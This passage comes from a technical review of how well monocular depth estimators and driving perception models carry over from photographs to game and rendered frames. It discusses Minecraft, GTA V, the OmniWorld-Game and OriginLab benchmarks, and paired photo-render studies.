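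MonoDepth therefore relied on the car's vertical position, not its size. If a similar network processed Minecraft frames, the oak that is too short for a real tree would cause no error as long as the base of its trunk was visible. Floating blocks would cause errors, and they are easy to create because most Minecraft blocks stay in place when the player removes whatever is below them. Chopping the bottom of a trunk, for example, leaves the rest in the air. If a block hangs 1 m above flat ground, 10 m from a player whose eyes are at 1.62 m, its lower edge is 0.62 m below eye level. A network that treated this edge as the point of ground contact would place the block at 10 × 1.62 / 0.62 ≈ 26 m.

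The network also has to detect the object. MonoDepth predicted flat road where a fridge and a dog had been pasted into street scenes. It did detect a plain black triangle, so the object did not have to be familiar. When a dark shadow was added under the fridge and the dog, the dog and the lower part of the fridge appeared in the depth map. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow beneath it. In Minecraft's standard Java graphics, blocks do not cast sun shadows, and a stone block on a stone floor has little contrast at its base, so a network like MonoDepth might miss it. These results come from one network trained on one dataset, and newer models may behave differently.

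Nugent and colleagues tested newer models on other kinds of unusual content. Placing a chair underwater raised the error by a smaller proportion than giving furniture a strange shape. When they added a bump to a desk, Depth Pro predicted a bump of roughly the right kind, but another model, UniDepthV2, predicted a flat surface. A model that smooths away unusual shapes could have trouble with Minecraft's stepped hills.

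They also placed thin bars in front of objects. In one case, Depth Anything V2 predicted that a chair's seat was nearly vertical. Iron bars and fences in Minecraft, or chain-link fences in *Grand Theft Auto V*, could have a similar effect. But the evidence is mixed. Bars gave the second-highest average error in the table after scale-and-shift alignment, but the lowest after scale-only alignment.

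In another test, the researchers enlarged an object and moved the camera so that the object still covered the same pixels. The models performed well, but the researchers had aligned each prediction to the object itself, so the result does not show that the models would estimate the distance to a miniature tree correctly.

*DepthCues* (2024) tests whether large pretrained image models can use six depth cues that people rely on: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. Models that do better on these tasks also tend to estimate depth better, according to a summary in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). This correlation does not establish that a depth estimator uses any particular cue.

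### Camera angle and field of view

A network that relies on vertical position also has to correct for camera tilt, which moves the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated tilts of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping KITTI images at different heights. On average, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map moved only 71% as far as it should have. In unedited images, where the car's motion tilted the camera, it moved 60% as far as it should have.

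Minecraft players look up and down by far more than 3 degrees. A network that used the ground formula but accounted for only 71% of a 10-degree downward tilt would place a point on the ground 4 m ahead at about 4.7 m, just beyond the default reach for blocks. Current models seem to handle tilt better. In the tests by Nugent and colleagues, panning or tilting the camera gave about the same average error as changing the lights. *Sphere-Depth* (2026) rotated 360-degree images by up to 40 degrees and found that errors were generally lowest near a level view and rose towards the extremes, but such images are unlike ordinary game frames.

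Roll, where the camera leans sideways, is a clearer problem. Tang and colleagues rotated photographs from five standard datasets. Depth Anything V2's AbsRel rose from 0.096 on level images to 0.109 for rolls of up to 15 degrees and 0.127 for rolls of up to 90 degrees. Marigold's rose from 0.130 to 0.200 over the full range. The researchers attribute this to people usually holding cameras level, and a training experiment supports them. Their baseline network's AbsRel rose from 0.100 to 0.135, but that of a version also trained on rotated images rose only from 0.104 to 0.119.

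This matters more for some games than others. Minecraft's camera stays level apart from slight bobbing and a brief lean when the player takes damage, while a first-person view from a banking plane in *Grand Theft Auto V* can roll much further.

Field of view matters in almost every game. Nugent and colleagues changed the focal length and moved the camera so that the main object stayed about the same size in the image. With scale-and-shift alignment, this made depth predictions more unstable than any other change did, and in one example it visibly warped Depth Pro's prediction of a desk. Alignment had already removed any uniform scale error, so a wide-angle game camera may cause distortions that correcting the focal length afterwards would not fix.

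### Which explanations have causal support for depth

The evidence is strongest for camera differences. Rolling the camera increased several current models' error on both photographs and renders, and training on rotated images reduced the effect. The evidence for focal length comes only from renders. Neither experiment measured uncorrected distance in metres, so the 6 m estimate for a Minecraft block 4 m away is still based only on geometry.

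Appearance differences can also cause depth errors. Removing or replacing textures clearly harmed networks trained only on KITTI, and painted relief misled current models. New materials made current models less consistent but had little effect on their average error, and colour and lighting mattered little where researchers tested them. The stronger claim, that models rely on texture over shape when the two conflict, has support only for classification. Bae and colleagues infer a similar reliance in CNN depth estimators from the networks' loss of accuracy, but they did not test images in which texture and shape implied different depths.

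The most direct evidence about content comes from the tests with pasted cars, a fridge and a dog, all run on a single network published before 2020. The tests on current models show that strange shapes and thin bars can cause errors, but not whether these models would estimate the wrong distance for a familiar object of the wrong size.

These experiments give no direct support to the common suggestion that models fail on game scenes because the images lack blur and sensor noise. Van Dijk and de Croon left out focus blur because KITTI's resolution is too low for it to be useful. Nugent and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, RoboDepth, that adds blur and noise to images, but a model that struggles with added blur may have no difficulty with a sharp game frame.

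Nugent and colleagues also changed only one property at a time. A Minecraft frame has unusual materials, shapes and field of view at once. The combined error could be larger than the error measured in any of these tests, or smaller if some of the errors cancel.

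## Benchmarks: depth estimates scored against the game engine's own depth

Game engines compute a distance for every pixel they draw, so researchers can score depth estimators on footage from commercial games without a laser scanner. Two groups have published such scores. One found much larger errors on game frames than on photographs. The other found that a model which leads on photographs came last on game frames. In both, the game frames also differed from the photographs in scene type and range of distances, which affect the scores.

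### Capturing depth from a commercial game

Publishers rarely give researchers access to a game's code, so researchers usually read the depth buffer while the game runs. *OmniWorld* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ReShade, a tool that hooks into a game's rendering and that players mostly use to add visual effects. The screen recorder OBS captured the picture at the same time. The resulting dataset, OmniWorld-Game, contains more than 18 million frames in 96,000 clips, or about 214 hours of play.

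Finding the right buffer takes work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative World Renderer*, used ReShade to record four million frames from two action games, *Cyberpunk 2077* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. They report that a single rendering pass exposes thousands of buffers, most of them irrelevant, and that games share no standard layout. For each game, they inspected sample frames, wrote rules to select the right buffers, and checked the captured data by re-rendering the picture and comparing it with the original. They had no reliable access to the view matrix, which gives the camera's position and direction. They also stretched the game across two monitors to record more data at once, which widened the field of view, so they cropped each frame to its centre before recording it. Overlooking a change like this would lead to the wrong focal length.

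Benchmark frames are often cleaner than the ones an agent receives. Zhou and colleagues removed the interface with a ReShade plug-in and discarded frames with motion blur. OriginLab, a company that sells game data, records each frame both with and without the interface. Scores on cleaned frames do not measure how much an item bar or a crosshair would reduce a depth estimator's accuracy.

Sky and glass cause a different problem, because the depth buffer holds a number for every pixel, even where that number is meaningless. Engines typically leave the sky at the farthest drawable distance. A window usually has the depth of whatever is behind it, so a model that correctly estimated the distance to the glass would be scored as wrong. OriginLab marks every pixel in its depth data as valid, so any sky counts towards the score. Photographic benchmarks tend to leave such pixels out. A laser scanner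 gets no return from the sky, and the ten-dataset benchmark used in Liu and colleagues' survey excludes ambiguous regions such as reflective surfaces.

Converting the buffer to distances requires the nearest and farthest drawable distances, n and f, which someone recording a closed game may have to guess. The conversion formula given earlier can be rearranged as

1/z = 1/n − b·(1/n − 1/f).

For surfaces well short of the far limit, a wrong n multiplies every depth by roughly the same factor, which alignment removes. A wrong f adds an offset to inverse depth, which rescaling cannot correct. If n is 0.1 m and f is really 1,000 m, a researcher who enters 100 m for f would calculate a depth of 9.2 m for a surface 10 m away, but 53 m for one 100 m away.

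A game's length unit may not be a metre. Zhou and colleagues rescale every prediction before scoring, and OriginLab's release contains only relative depth, so neither benchmark tests whether a model's estimates in metres are correct. An agent would need correct estimates to decide whether a block is within reach.

### Nine models on OmniWorld-Game

For single-frame depth, Zhou and colleagues used the first 200 frames of 18 test sequences. These 3,600 frames amount to only two and a half minutes of play at 24 frames per second. They tested nine models, seven of which reconstruct a scene from two or more images but can also run on one. The other two, MoGe-1 and MoGe-2, are designed for single images. The figures below are from the September 2025 version of the paper. Zhou and colleagues published a later version at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, with the same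 claims in its abstract.

*π³* (2025), which introduces another reconstruction model, gives scores for the same nine models on four widely used test sets. Both papers align predictions the same way, multiplying each predicted depth map by its own scale factor and fitting no offset. NYU consists of photographs of rooms, and Bonn shows people moving around indoors. Sintel is an animated fantasy film. The table gives AbsRel, then threshold accuracy in the last two columns.

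| Model | NYU | Bonn | KITTI | Sintel | OmniWorld-Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.277, 68.7% | 0.401, 58.9% |
| MoGe-1 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.273, 69.5% | 0.459, 58.6% |
| MASt3R | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.413, 56.9% | 0.485, 56.0% |
| VGGT | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.082 | 0.335, 59.9% | 0.531, 55.4% |
| CUT3R | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.418, 52.0% | 0.624, 51.8% |
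| FLARE | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.312 | 0.606, 40.2% | 0.664, 47.5% |
| MonST3R | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.402, 52.5% | 0.670, 49.3% |
| DUSt3R | 0.081 | 0.139 | 0.109 | 0.488, 53.2% | 0.742, 46.0% |
| Fast3R | 0.093 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.544, 50.9% | 0.755, 40.4% |

Every model had its highest AbsRel on the game frames. Even for MoGe-2, the best of them, about four in ten pixels fell outside the 1.25 threshold after rescaling. DUSt3R's error on the game frames was about seven times its error on KITTI and nine times that on NYU.

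The model's game error was only 1.5 times its Sintel error, though. Across the nine models, the game error was 1.1 to 1.7 times the Sintel error, while the Sintel error was roughly two to five times each model's worst photographic score. Most of the increase therefore appears on Sintel, a film unrelated to games. Rendering could be the cause, since Sintel's frames are also rendered, but so could the film's dragons, fast movement and wide landscapes, which the photographic sets lack.

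The game frames look less exceptional when scored by threshold accuracy. CUT3R placed 52% of pixels within the threshold on both Sintel and OmniWorld-Game, and FLARE did better on OmniWorld-Game than on Sintel. Yet both models had a higher AbsRel on the game frames, probably because AbsRel has no upper limit when a predicted depth is too large, while the error from an underestimate can't exceed 1. A surface 1 m away with a predicted depth of 5 m has an error of 4. If one pixel in twenty were predicted to be five times too far away, those pixels would add 0.2 to the average, about the size of CUT3R's increase.

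Those pixels might belong to the player's hands or weapon, because most of OmniWorld-Game is in first person. Many games draw these with a separate field of view to stop them poking through walls, so their place in the image may not match their depth in the buffer. This is a guess, and testing it would require breaking down the errors by region.

At least two of the nine models, CUT3R and MoGe-2, learned from rendered images as well as photographs. CUT3R's training data includes the rendered dataset TartanAir. This exposure to renders was not enough to make the models accurate on game frames.

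### Why fitting an offset halves the video error

Zhou and colleagues also tested seven of the models on video, using the first 100 frames of the same sequences. Such tests apply a single alignment to a whole sequence. VGGT had the lowest error, with an AbsRel of 0.440 after scale-only alignment. Fitting an offset as well reduced its AbsRel to 0.194 and raised its threshold accuracy from 62.5% to 75.5%.

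They do not explain the drop, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model places everything 3 m too far away, so it predicts 5, 7 and 13 m for surfaces at 2, 4 and 10 m. Scaling by the median ratio, 4/7, gives 2.9, 4 and 7.4 m, with an AbsRel of 0.23. The nearest surface is still too far away and the farthest is now too near. Subtracting 3 m from each prediction instead removes the error completely. A large improvement from the offset therefore suggests that much of VGGT's error was a shift of this kind, fairly constant over each sequence, because a single offset could not have removed so much of the error if it had varied from frame to frame.

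The other six models improved as well:

| Model | Scale only | Scale and shift |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| MASt3R | 0.482 | 0.217 |
| MonST3R | 0.669 | 0.272 |
| CUT3R | 0.690 | 0.429 |
| DUSt3R | 0.709 | 0.379 |
| Fast3R | 0.741 | 0.464 |
| FLARE | 0.757 | 0.511 |

The offset makes little difference on photographs. In Zhou and colleagues' figures, it changed DUSt3R's video error from 0.143 to 0.135 on KITTI and from 0.151 to 0.152 on Bonn. So something about the game footage causes errors in seven different models that an offset can reduce.

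One explanation is that the models compress the range of depths in large game scenes and place near surfaces too far away relative to distant ones. Another is that the reference depth is slightly wrong. A wrong value for the far limit would distort the reference in the same way for every model, and a fitted offset would absorb at least part of the distortion. Some of the apparent failure would then come from the benchmark. The published averages fit either explanation. A wrong focal length is a less likely cause, because scale-only alignment already removes its main effect.

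Fitting an offset can raise AbsRel, because the fit may minimise a different quantity. On Sintel, CUT3R's AbsRel on video rose from 0.417 to 0.537 with the offset, even though more pixels came within the threshold.

The scale-only figure is more informative for an agent, because an agent can set the scale from one known distance but needs at least two to find an offset as well. The offset also causes the largest relative errors at close range. A 3 m offset more than doubles the estimated distance to a wall 2 m away but adds only 8% to the estimate for a tower 40 m away.

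### Fine-tuning on game frames

Zhou and colleagues then trained DUSt3R and CUT3R further on a mix of OmniWorld-Game and part of each model's original training data. They scored single-frame depth on the film and the three photographic sets. Each cell gives AbsRel before and after this extra training.

| Model | Sintel | Bonn | KITTI | NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.488 → 0.370 | 0.139 → 0.067 | 0.109 → 0.088 | 0.081 → 0.089 |
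| CUT3R | 0.420 → 0.408 | 0.058 → 0.075 | 0.097 → 0.087 | 0.081 → 0.075 |

Six of the eight errors fell, and DUSt3R's error on Bonn roughly halved. But DUSt3R got worse on NYU and CUT3R got worse on Bonn, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The video results are similar. CUT3R improved or stayed level on every set, and its AbsRel on Sintel with an offset fell from 0.537 to 0.314 after fine-tuning. DUSt3R's video threshold accuracy on KITTI fell slightly, from 81.4% to 80.0%.

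None of these depth tests used game frames. They show that game data can improve depth estimates on photographs and an animated film, but not whether it does so in games. The only fine-tuned model scored on OmniWorld-Game itself was AC3D, which generates video instead of estimating depth. After fine-tuning, its error in following a requested camera path fell by about a third.

The published models used for comparison also had less training in total. A fairer test would give another copy of DUSt3R the same amount of extra training on its original data alone. The benefit may come more from movement in the training data than from anything specific to games. MonST3R, a version of DUSt3R that other researchers fine-tuned on several datasets with moving objects, has an error of 0.069 on Bonn, almost the same as DUSt3R fine-tuned on game frames.

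### OriginLab's reversed ranking

The second set of scores comes from OriginLab. GamesBeat's *Origin Lab AI* says the company has exclusive partnerships with more than 20 game publishers, covering over 50 titles, and a contract with a leading AI lab. OriginLab therefore has a commercial interest in showing that game data is useful.

OriginLab's Game-Depth dataset (2026) has 48,615 frames from 98 play sessions in ten unnamed games. The scenes include forests, off-road driving and shooters, and none are indoors. OriginLab used 17,799 of the frames to train a depth model with the design and training recipe of Lotus, an existing depth estimator that adapts an image generator. The new model is built on Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator trained on pictures from the web. *Lotus Game-Depth*, the page that accompanies the model, describes it as trained from scratch with no real data, but "from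 scratch" presumably refers only to the depth training.

OriginLab compared this model with Lotus, Marigold and Depth Anything V2 on photographs and on 999 game frames, after aligning scale and shift. The table gives the absolute relative error (AbsRel).

| Model | KITTI | NYU | Game frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-trained model | 0.191 | 0.149 | 0.050 |
| Lotus | 0.224 | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| Marigold | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.074 |
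| Depth Anything V2 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.098 |

Depth Anything V2 scores far better than the other models on both sets of photographs but ranks last on the game frames. OriginLab takes this to mean that its data contains structure that existing models have not yet learned.

Another possible reason is that the game-trained model was trained on all five games in the test set, although on different sessions, which gave it an advantage over the other three models. This cannot explain why Lotus and Marigold also beat Depth Anything V2. Lotus was trained to estimate depth on renders, 54,000 of interiors and 20,000 from a driving simulator, so familiarity with rendered images might have helped it.

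The way OriginLab stores depth could also affect the scores. Its release uses a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with the logarithm of distance and has no conversion to metres. The company also reports the average absolute error after alignment, which is between 0.55 and 0.58 times the AbsRel for all four models. One would expect such a steady ratio if the relative error were computed on the 0-to-1 values instead of on distances. If so, the game column is not comparable with the other two, and Marigold's 0.074 does not mean that it is three times as accurate on games as on KITTI.

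Liu and colleagues class Depth Anything V2 as a model of disparity, which is proportional to inverse depth. Inverse depth is not linear in log depth, so even a perfect prediction could show an error if OriginLab fitted one directly to the other. For surfaces at 2, 4 and 10 m, on a log scale from 1 to 100 m, a perfect inverse-depth map would have an AbsRel of about 0.05, equal to the game-trained model's entire error. OriginLab says it handled each model's output convention separately, which may have avoided the problem. Liu and colleagues also class Lotus as a disparity model, and it still beat Depth Anything V2, so this mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

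OriginLab calls Depth Anything V2 a "real-data reference" and says that it learned from a huge quantity of labelled real data. The paper "Depth Anything V2" contradicts this, because a model trained only on renders produced the labels for those photographs. The reversed ranking is therefore not a comparison of real and synthetic depth data. It could still reflect a domain gap in the images, since the released versions learned from photographs.

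### Does appearance or layout explain the transfer?

Results in the other direction, from game frames to photographs, were mixed. On KITTI, the game-trained model had a lower error than Lotus with about a quarter as many training images, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.189 to 0.194 and 0.221 to 0.226) do not overlap. These intervals cover only the choice of test images. OriginLab trained its model once, so they do not show how much a second training run might differ. Lotus was better on NYU's rooms, but after OriginLab fine-tuned both models on NYU photographs, their errors were nearly equal at 0.116 and 0.115. In an earlier comparison, the game-trained model had a larger advantage, which disappeared once OriginLab tuned the learning rate for both models.

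To find out why the model did better on streets than in rooms, OriginLab compared the datasets. It first passed the images through DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and calculated the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of vectors. The game frames were closer to NYU (0.98) than to KITTI (1.32). To compare layout, OriginLab then measured how consistently distance increases from the bottom of an image to the top, as it does over open ground. The game frames had a median correlation of −0.79, closer to KITTI (−0.82) than to NYU (−0.56), where values nearer −1 mean a stronger pattern.

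OriginLab concludes that the model learned geometry rather than appearance. This agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth estimated a car's distance from its vertical position in the image. But the evidence is a correlation across only two photographic datasets, and DINOv2's vectors depend on the objects in a picture as well as its textures and colours, so they do not measure appearance alone. The company plans a more direct test that would keep the game images but corrupt their depth labels.

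It also acknowledges a simpler explanation for the KITTI result. Nearly three quarters of Lotus's training images were interiors, while all of the game frames were outdoors, so the game-trained model may have won because its training scenes were more like streets. Comparing it with a model trained only on the outdoor part of Lotus's data would help to settle this. OriginLab also used the released Lotus model, which Lotus's developers had trained on their own schedule, so the comparison does not control for differences in training.

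### Depth range, scene type and motion

The range of depths in a scene can by itself change AbsRel greatly, even though AbsRel is a relative measure. A model that predicts the same depth everywhere, with its scale aligned to the median, has an AbsRel of 0.25 in a room with surfaces at 2, 3 and 4 m, but 3.3 in a landscape with surfaces at 2, 20 and 200 m. Part of the difference between DUSt3R's 0.081 on NYU and 0.742 on game frames could therefore come from moving outdoors. *π³* cites earlier work that found scale ambiguity to be a bigger problem outdoors. KITTI is also outdoors and has low errors, but its streets look much alike, and its camera is mounted on a car roof at nearly the same height and tilt throughout.

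Scene type can matter as much as range. *π³* also reports that, on NYU, the indoor metric version of Depth Anything V2 had an AbsRel of 0.081 and the outdoor metric version 0.172. Both were tested on the same photographs, so rendering in the test images cannot explain the difference.

Models also lose accuracy when they move between sets of real images. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) reports that depth models trained on existing driving datasets do well on their own test images but fail to generalise to its new recordings. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tested three image-editing models on depth estimation. The best threshold accuracy on a set of large outdoor photographs was 54.8%, slightly below MoGe-2's 58.9% on game frames, although the editing models had no training in depth estimation and the test allowed an offset. Scores can also change with the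 state of a single scene. *Same Scene, Different Story* (2026) tested ten models on 100 scenes, each in several states, and found significant changes for all ten. For seven of them, the hardest change was from a cluttered scene to one with an interaction taking place.

Motion seems a weaker explanation for the single-frame errors. If DUSt3R failed on game frames mainly because it had seen few moving objects, MonST3R should have done much better. Its extra training halved the error on Bonn's moving people, from 0.139 to 0.069, but reduced the error on OmniWorld-Game by only a tenth, from 0.742 to 0.670. Three of the four datasets in that training were rendered, so unfamiliarity with renders in general also seems an incomplete explanation.

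The reference depths also have different flaws. Sensors measure the depth of photographed scenes imperfectly, and Hu and colleagues left out datasets recorded with Kinect depth cameras because the depth data was noisy, biased and incomplete. A game's depth buffer has a value for every blade of grass, including fine edges that a laser scanner would miss.

Results on OmniWorld-Game and Game-Depth therefore show that some models do badly on some game footage, but not how much of the error comes from rendering. *PXDepth* (2026) uses a common benchmark of eight datasets, of which only Sintel is rendered, so good results on that benchmark are weak evidence of performance on games. OmniWorld-Game is also becoming less useful as a test on unfamiliar data. Zhou and colleagues left *π³* out of their comparison because its training data included OmniWorld-Game, and *OmniPoint* (2026) lists the dataset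 among the 29 it uses for training.

### Minecraft with only the shader changed

One Minecraft experiment does hold the scene constant. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Impacts from Datasets to Monocular Depth Estimation (MDE) Models*, built MineNavi, a set of Minecraft images with exact depth, to imitate the view from an aircraft. The camera has a 70° field of view, and depths reach 576 m. They recorded the same flight paths through the same scene three times, once with standard graphics and twice with shaders, add-ons that change how the game draws light and surfaces. They then trained Monodepth2 separately on each version and tested each trained network on all three. Each cell gives AbsRel, then threshold accuracy.

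| Training images | Tested on standard graphics | Tested on medium shader | Tested on high shader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard graphics | 0.207, 68.9% | 0.326, 52.4% | 0.311, 52.8% |
| Medium shader | 0.436, 42.5% | 0.148, 81.3% | 0.158, 77.4% |
| High shader | 0.439, 43.0% | 0.156, 77.8% | 0.143, 81.6% |

When the network trained on the high shader was tested on standard graphics, its error tripled from 0.143 to 0.439. The scene, the camera and the true distances were the same, so the change in appearance must have caused the increase. Switching between the two shaders made little difference. The network trained on standard graphics lost less accuracy when tested on the shaders. Giving ordinary Minecraft frames to a photograph-trained model is a similar change from detailed lighting to plain surfaces, which was the more damaging direction in this test.

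Every network in the comparison was trained on only 10,000 samples, all from Minecraft, so the scores don't show how a model trained on millions of photographs would do. Wang and colleagues argue that the jagged shapes of blocks don't matter at the scale of an aircraft's view, but the shapes matter much more to a player standing 4 m from a block.

MineNavi also provides some evidence on motion blur, which most photographs taken on the move contain and many game frames lack. Monodepth2 trained on heavily blurred Minecraft images had an AbsRel of 0.191 on heavily blurred test images and 0.253 on sharp ones. But when trained on moderately blurred images, it scored 0.203 on sharp images, which was better than the 0.221 it scored when trained on sharp images.

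## Paired comparisons: the same scene photographed and rendered

The Minecraft shader experiment held the scene constant, but both versions were renders and the networks had learned only from Minecraft. Testing a photograph-trained model the same way requires a photograph and a render of the same scene from the same viewpoint. Because content and camera match, any drop in accuracy on the render comes from the rendering. Pairing also removes the differences in depth range and scene type that made the benchmark scores hard to interpret.

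A paired test needs a scene that exists in reality, and no photograph matches a Minecraft hillside. Paired tests are therefore more relevant to realistic games such as *Grand Theft Auto V*. Most come from driving research, where developers need to know whether a car's software reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones.

### Four driving models on re-rendered street scenes

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues tested four models on photographs and on renders of the same views. The models had been trained on nuScenes, a public collection of city drives recorded with six cameras. The renders came from NeuRAD, a neural radiance field (NeRF) for driving scenes. A NeRF is a network that learns from photographs of one scene what colour and density to assign to each point in it. To draw a pixel, the program combines these values along the line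 of sight. The researchers trained NeuRAD without the test photographs. They used 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain, because neural renderers could not yet reproduce lens flare or water spray.

FCOS3D estimates the 3D positions of objects from a single image, while PETR and BEVFormer combine images from several cameras. MapTRv2 maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a model finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections.

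| Model | mAP on photographs | mAP on renders | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% |

PETR and BEVFormer were about equally accurate on photographs, but PETR lost twice as much accuracy on the renders. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to robustness. Lindström and colleagues say MapTRv2's accuracy dropped only a little because NeuRAD often renders static surroundings more accurately than moving objects.

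It matters to an agent whether a detector misses objects or misplaces them, and a second score, the nuScenes detection score, helps separate these errors. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures how well the model estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects it finds. Subtracting the mAP half shows that this second measure fell only from 47.4 to 44.1 for FCOS3D and from 58.6 to 56.3 for BEVFormer, so most of the loss came from missed or false detections.

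But this does not rule out large distance errors. The quality measure includes only detections within 2 m of the true position, so a car placed 5 m too far away counts as one missed car and one false detection. FCOS3D, the only one of the three detectors that works from a single image, had the largest drop, which is consistent with distance errors. This is only weak evidence, because FCOS3D also differs from the others in design.

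### Failing on the same objects

A detector can get the same mAP on photographs and on renders of the same scenes while making different mistakes. For example, it may miss the cyclist in the photograph and the van in the render. A developer who tests in simulation would then work on the missed van instead of the missed cyclist.

Lindström and colleagues therefore also measured detection agreement. They treated each model's detections on the photographs as ground truth and scored its detections on the renders against them, using the nuScenes detection score. Then they swapped the two sets and averaged the results. Identical detections would score 100. FCOS3D scored 46.3, PETR 55.4 and BEVFormer 76.6, and agreement was lower for more distant objects. The calculation needs no human labels, but a model that made the same mistakes on both versions would also score 100.

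Instance Performance Difference, which Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, introduced, compares individual objects. For each one, it takes the overlap between the predicted box and the true box, from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for a perfect fit. The metric is the average absolute difference in overlap between the photographed and rendered versions. In this invented example, one street has two different renders:

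| Object | Photograph | Render A | Render B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Van | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Far car | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average overlap | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Instance Performance Difference | – | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Render A has the same average overlap as the photograph, but the detector does well on exactly the objects it struggled with in the photograph. The overlaps for individual objects differ by 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, an average of 0.60. Render B lowers every overlap by 0.1, but the same objects remain hard, so it is much better for predicting failures.

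Chen and Negrut applied the metric to photographs of artificial lunar terrain and to two sets of matching renders, which differed in how surfaces reflected light. For a rock detector trained on the photographs, the difference between photographs and renders was 0.23 with a general-purpose reflection model and 0.32 with the Hapke model, which scientists use for planetary soil. In this one test, the more specialised model did not bring the renders closer to the photographs, as measured with the detector.

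The metric ignores false detections because it considers only the best-fitting box for each real object, and because it takes an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the photograph or the render was easier. It also needs a baseline, because a detector's output can change between two nearly identical photographs. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022), an earlier study of traffic cones, suggests comparing real images with other real images to measure normal variation. Elmquist and colleagues also doubt that exact pairs exist outside a tightly controlled laboratory, so they compare groups of objects in similar surroundings.

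Researchers can also start with a render and recreate it in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes 53 rendered car interiors that researchers rebuilt in a real vehicle with props such as a phone and a baby seat. A system based on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the features checked. For features of the driver, such as emotion, it was right on one version and wrong on the other only 2% of the time, but it often misclassified luggage in the back and seat belts worn over a black shirt.

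A model that gives the same output for a photograph and its rendered counterpart may still rely on different parts of each image. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would shift a driving model's output by a set amount, and mapped where that change fell. They compared these maps for KITTI photographs and synthetic counterparts from ten image generators. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked high for visual similarity and matching output, yet the maps differed markedly. On scenes the generators had not trained on, agreement in output was almost uncorrelated with agreement between the maps. Some of this may be noise, since a second way of making the maps often ranked the generators differently. If the finding holds, a model that gives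 the right steering angle in a game could be relying on the sky, and might fail when the weather changes.

### Three remedies and their cost on photographs

Lindström and colleagues tried to make the models more robust by fine-tuning them in three ways. The first added noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution to ordinary photographs. The second replaced some photographs with NeuRAD renders, which were available for about 16% of the training images. The third used an image-to-image network, trained on pairs of photographs and renders, to add NeRF-like flaws to photographs. This network worked on any photograph, so it could easily cover the whole training set. Each table cell gives mAP on photographs, then on renders.

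| Fine-tuning images | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 32.2, 13.5 | 38.6, 20.2 | 38.4, 29.1 | 64.5, 54.0 |
| Noise, blur and colour changes | 32.5, 13.5 | 34.0, 20.4 | 38.9, 31.0 | 65.1, 55.2 |
| Some NeRF renders | 31.2, 23.5 | 35.1, 29.3 | 38.5, 31.7 | 64.9, 56.0 |
| Photographs with NeRF-like flaws | 32.5, 24.5 | 31.4, 26.1 | 37.5, 33.0 | 62.5, 56.8 |

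Training with generic noise and blur did not improve FCOS3D's score on renders, while training on real or imitated NeRF flaws raised it by about 75% or more. The models needed training examples of the specific flaws that appear in the renders. Every model was still less accurate on renders than on photographs.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning on such images causes "little to no performance degradation on real data". That holds for FCOS3D, BEVFormer and MapTRv2, which lost at most 2 points, but PETR lost 7.2 points with the imitated flaws, almost a fifth of its accuracy. The images may not explain all of that loss. The researchers fine-tuned PETR on unaltered photographs with a learning rate 2,000 times smaller than in the other three runs, so that version barely changed from the original. PETR also lost 4.6 points with the noise and blur, which suggests that the larger training steps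 caused some of the loss.

### How much depends on the renderer

The drops for NeuRAD images are not estimates of what would happen in *Grand Theft Auto V*, because NeuRAD's flaws differ from a game engine's. NeuRAD learns from photographs of the actual street, so its colours and lighting start close to reality, but it can blur detail. It also treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians. A game engine draws a pedestrian's outline sharply but only approximates the materials and light.

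Neural renderers also differ greatly from one another. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested BEVFormer, a detector trained on real images, on renders of San Francisco streets from three programs. The detector scored an mAP of 40.9 on real images. The table gives its mAP on renders with the camera on its original route and with the camera shifted 2 m sideways.

| Renderer | Original route | 2 m sideways |
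|---|---|---|
| UniSim | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| FVS | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| Instant-NGP | 22.6 | 18.1 |

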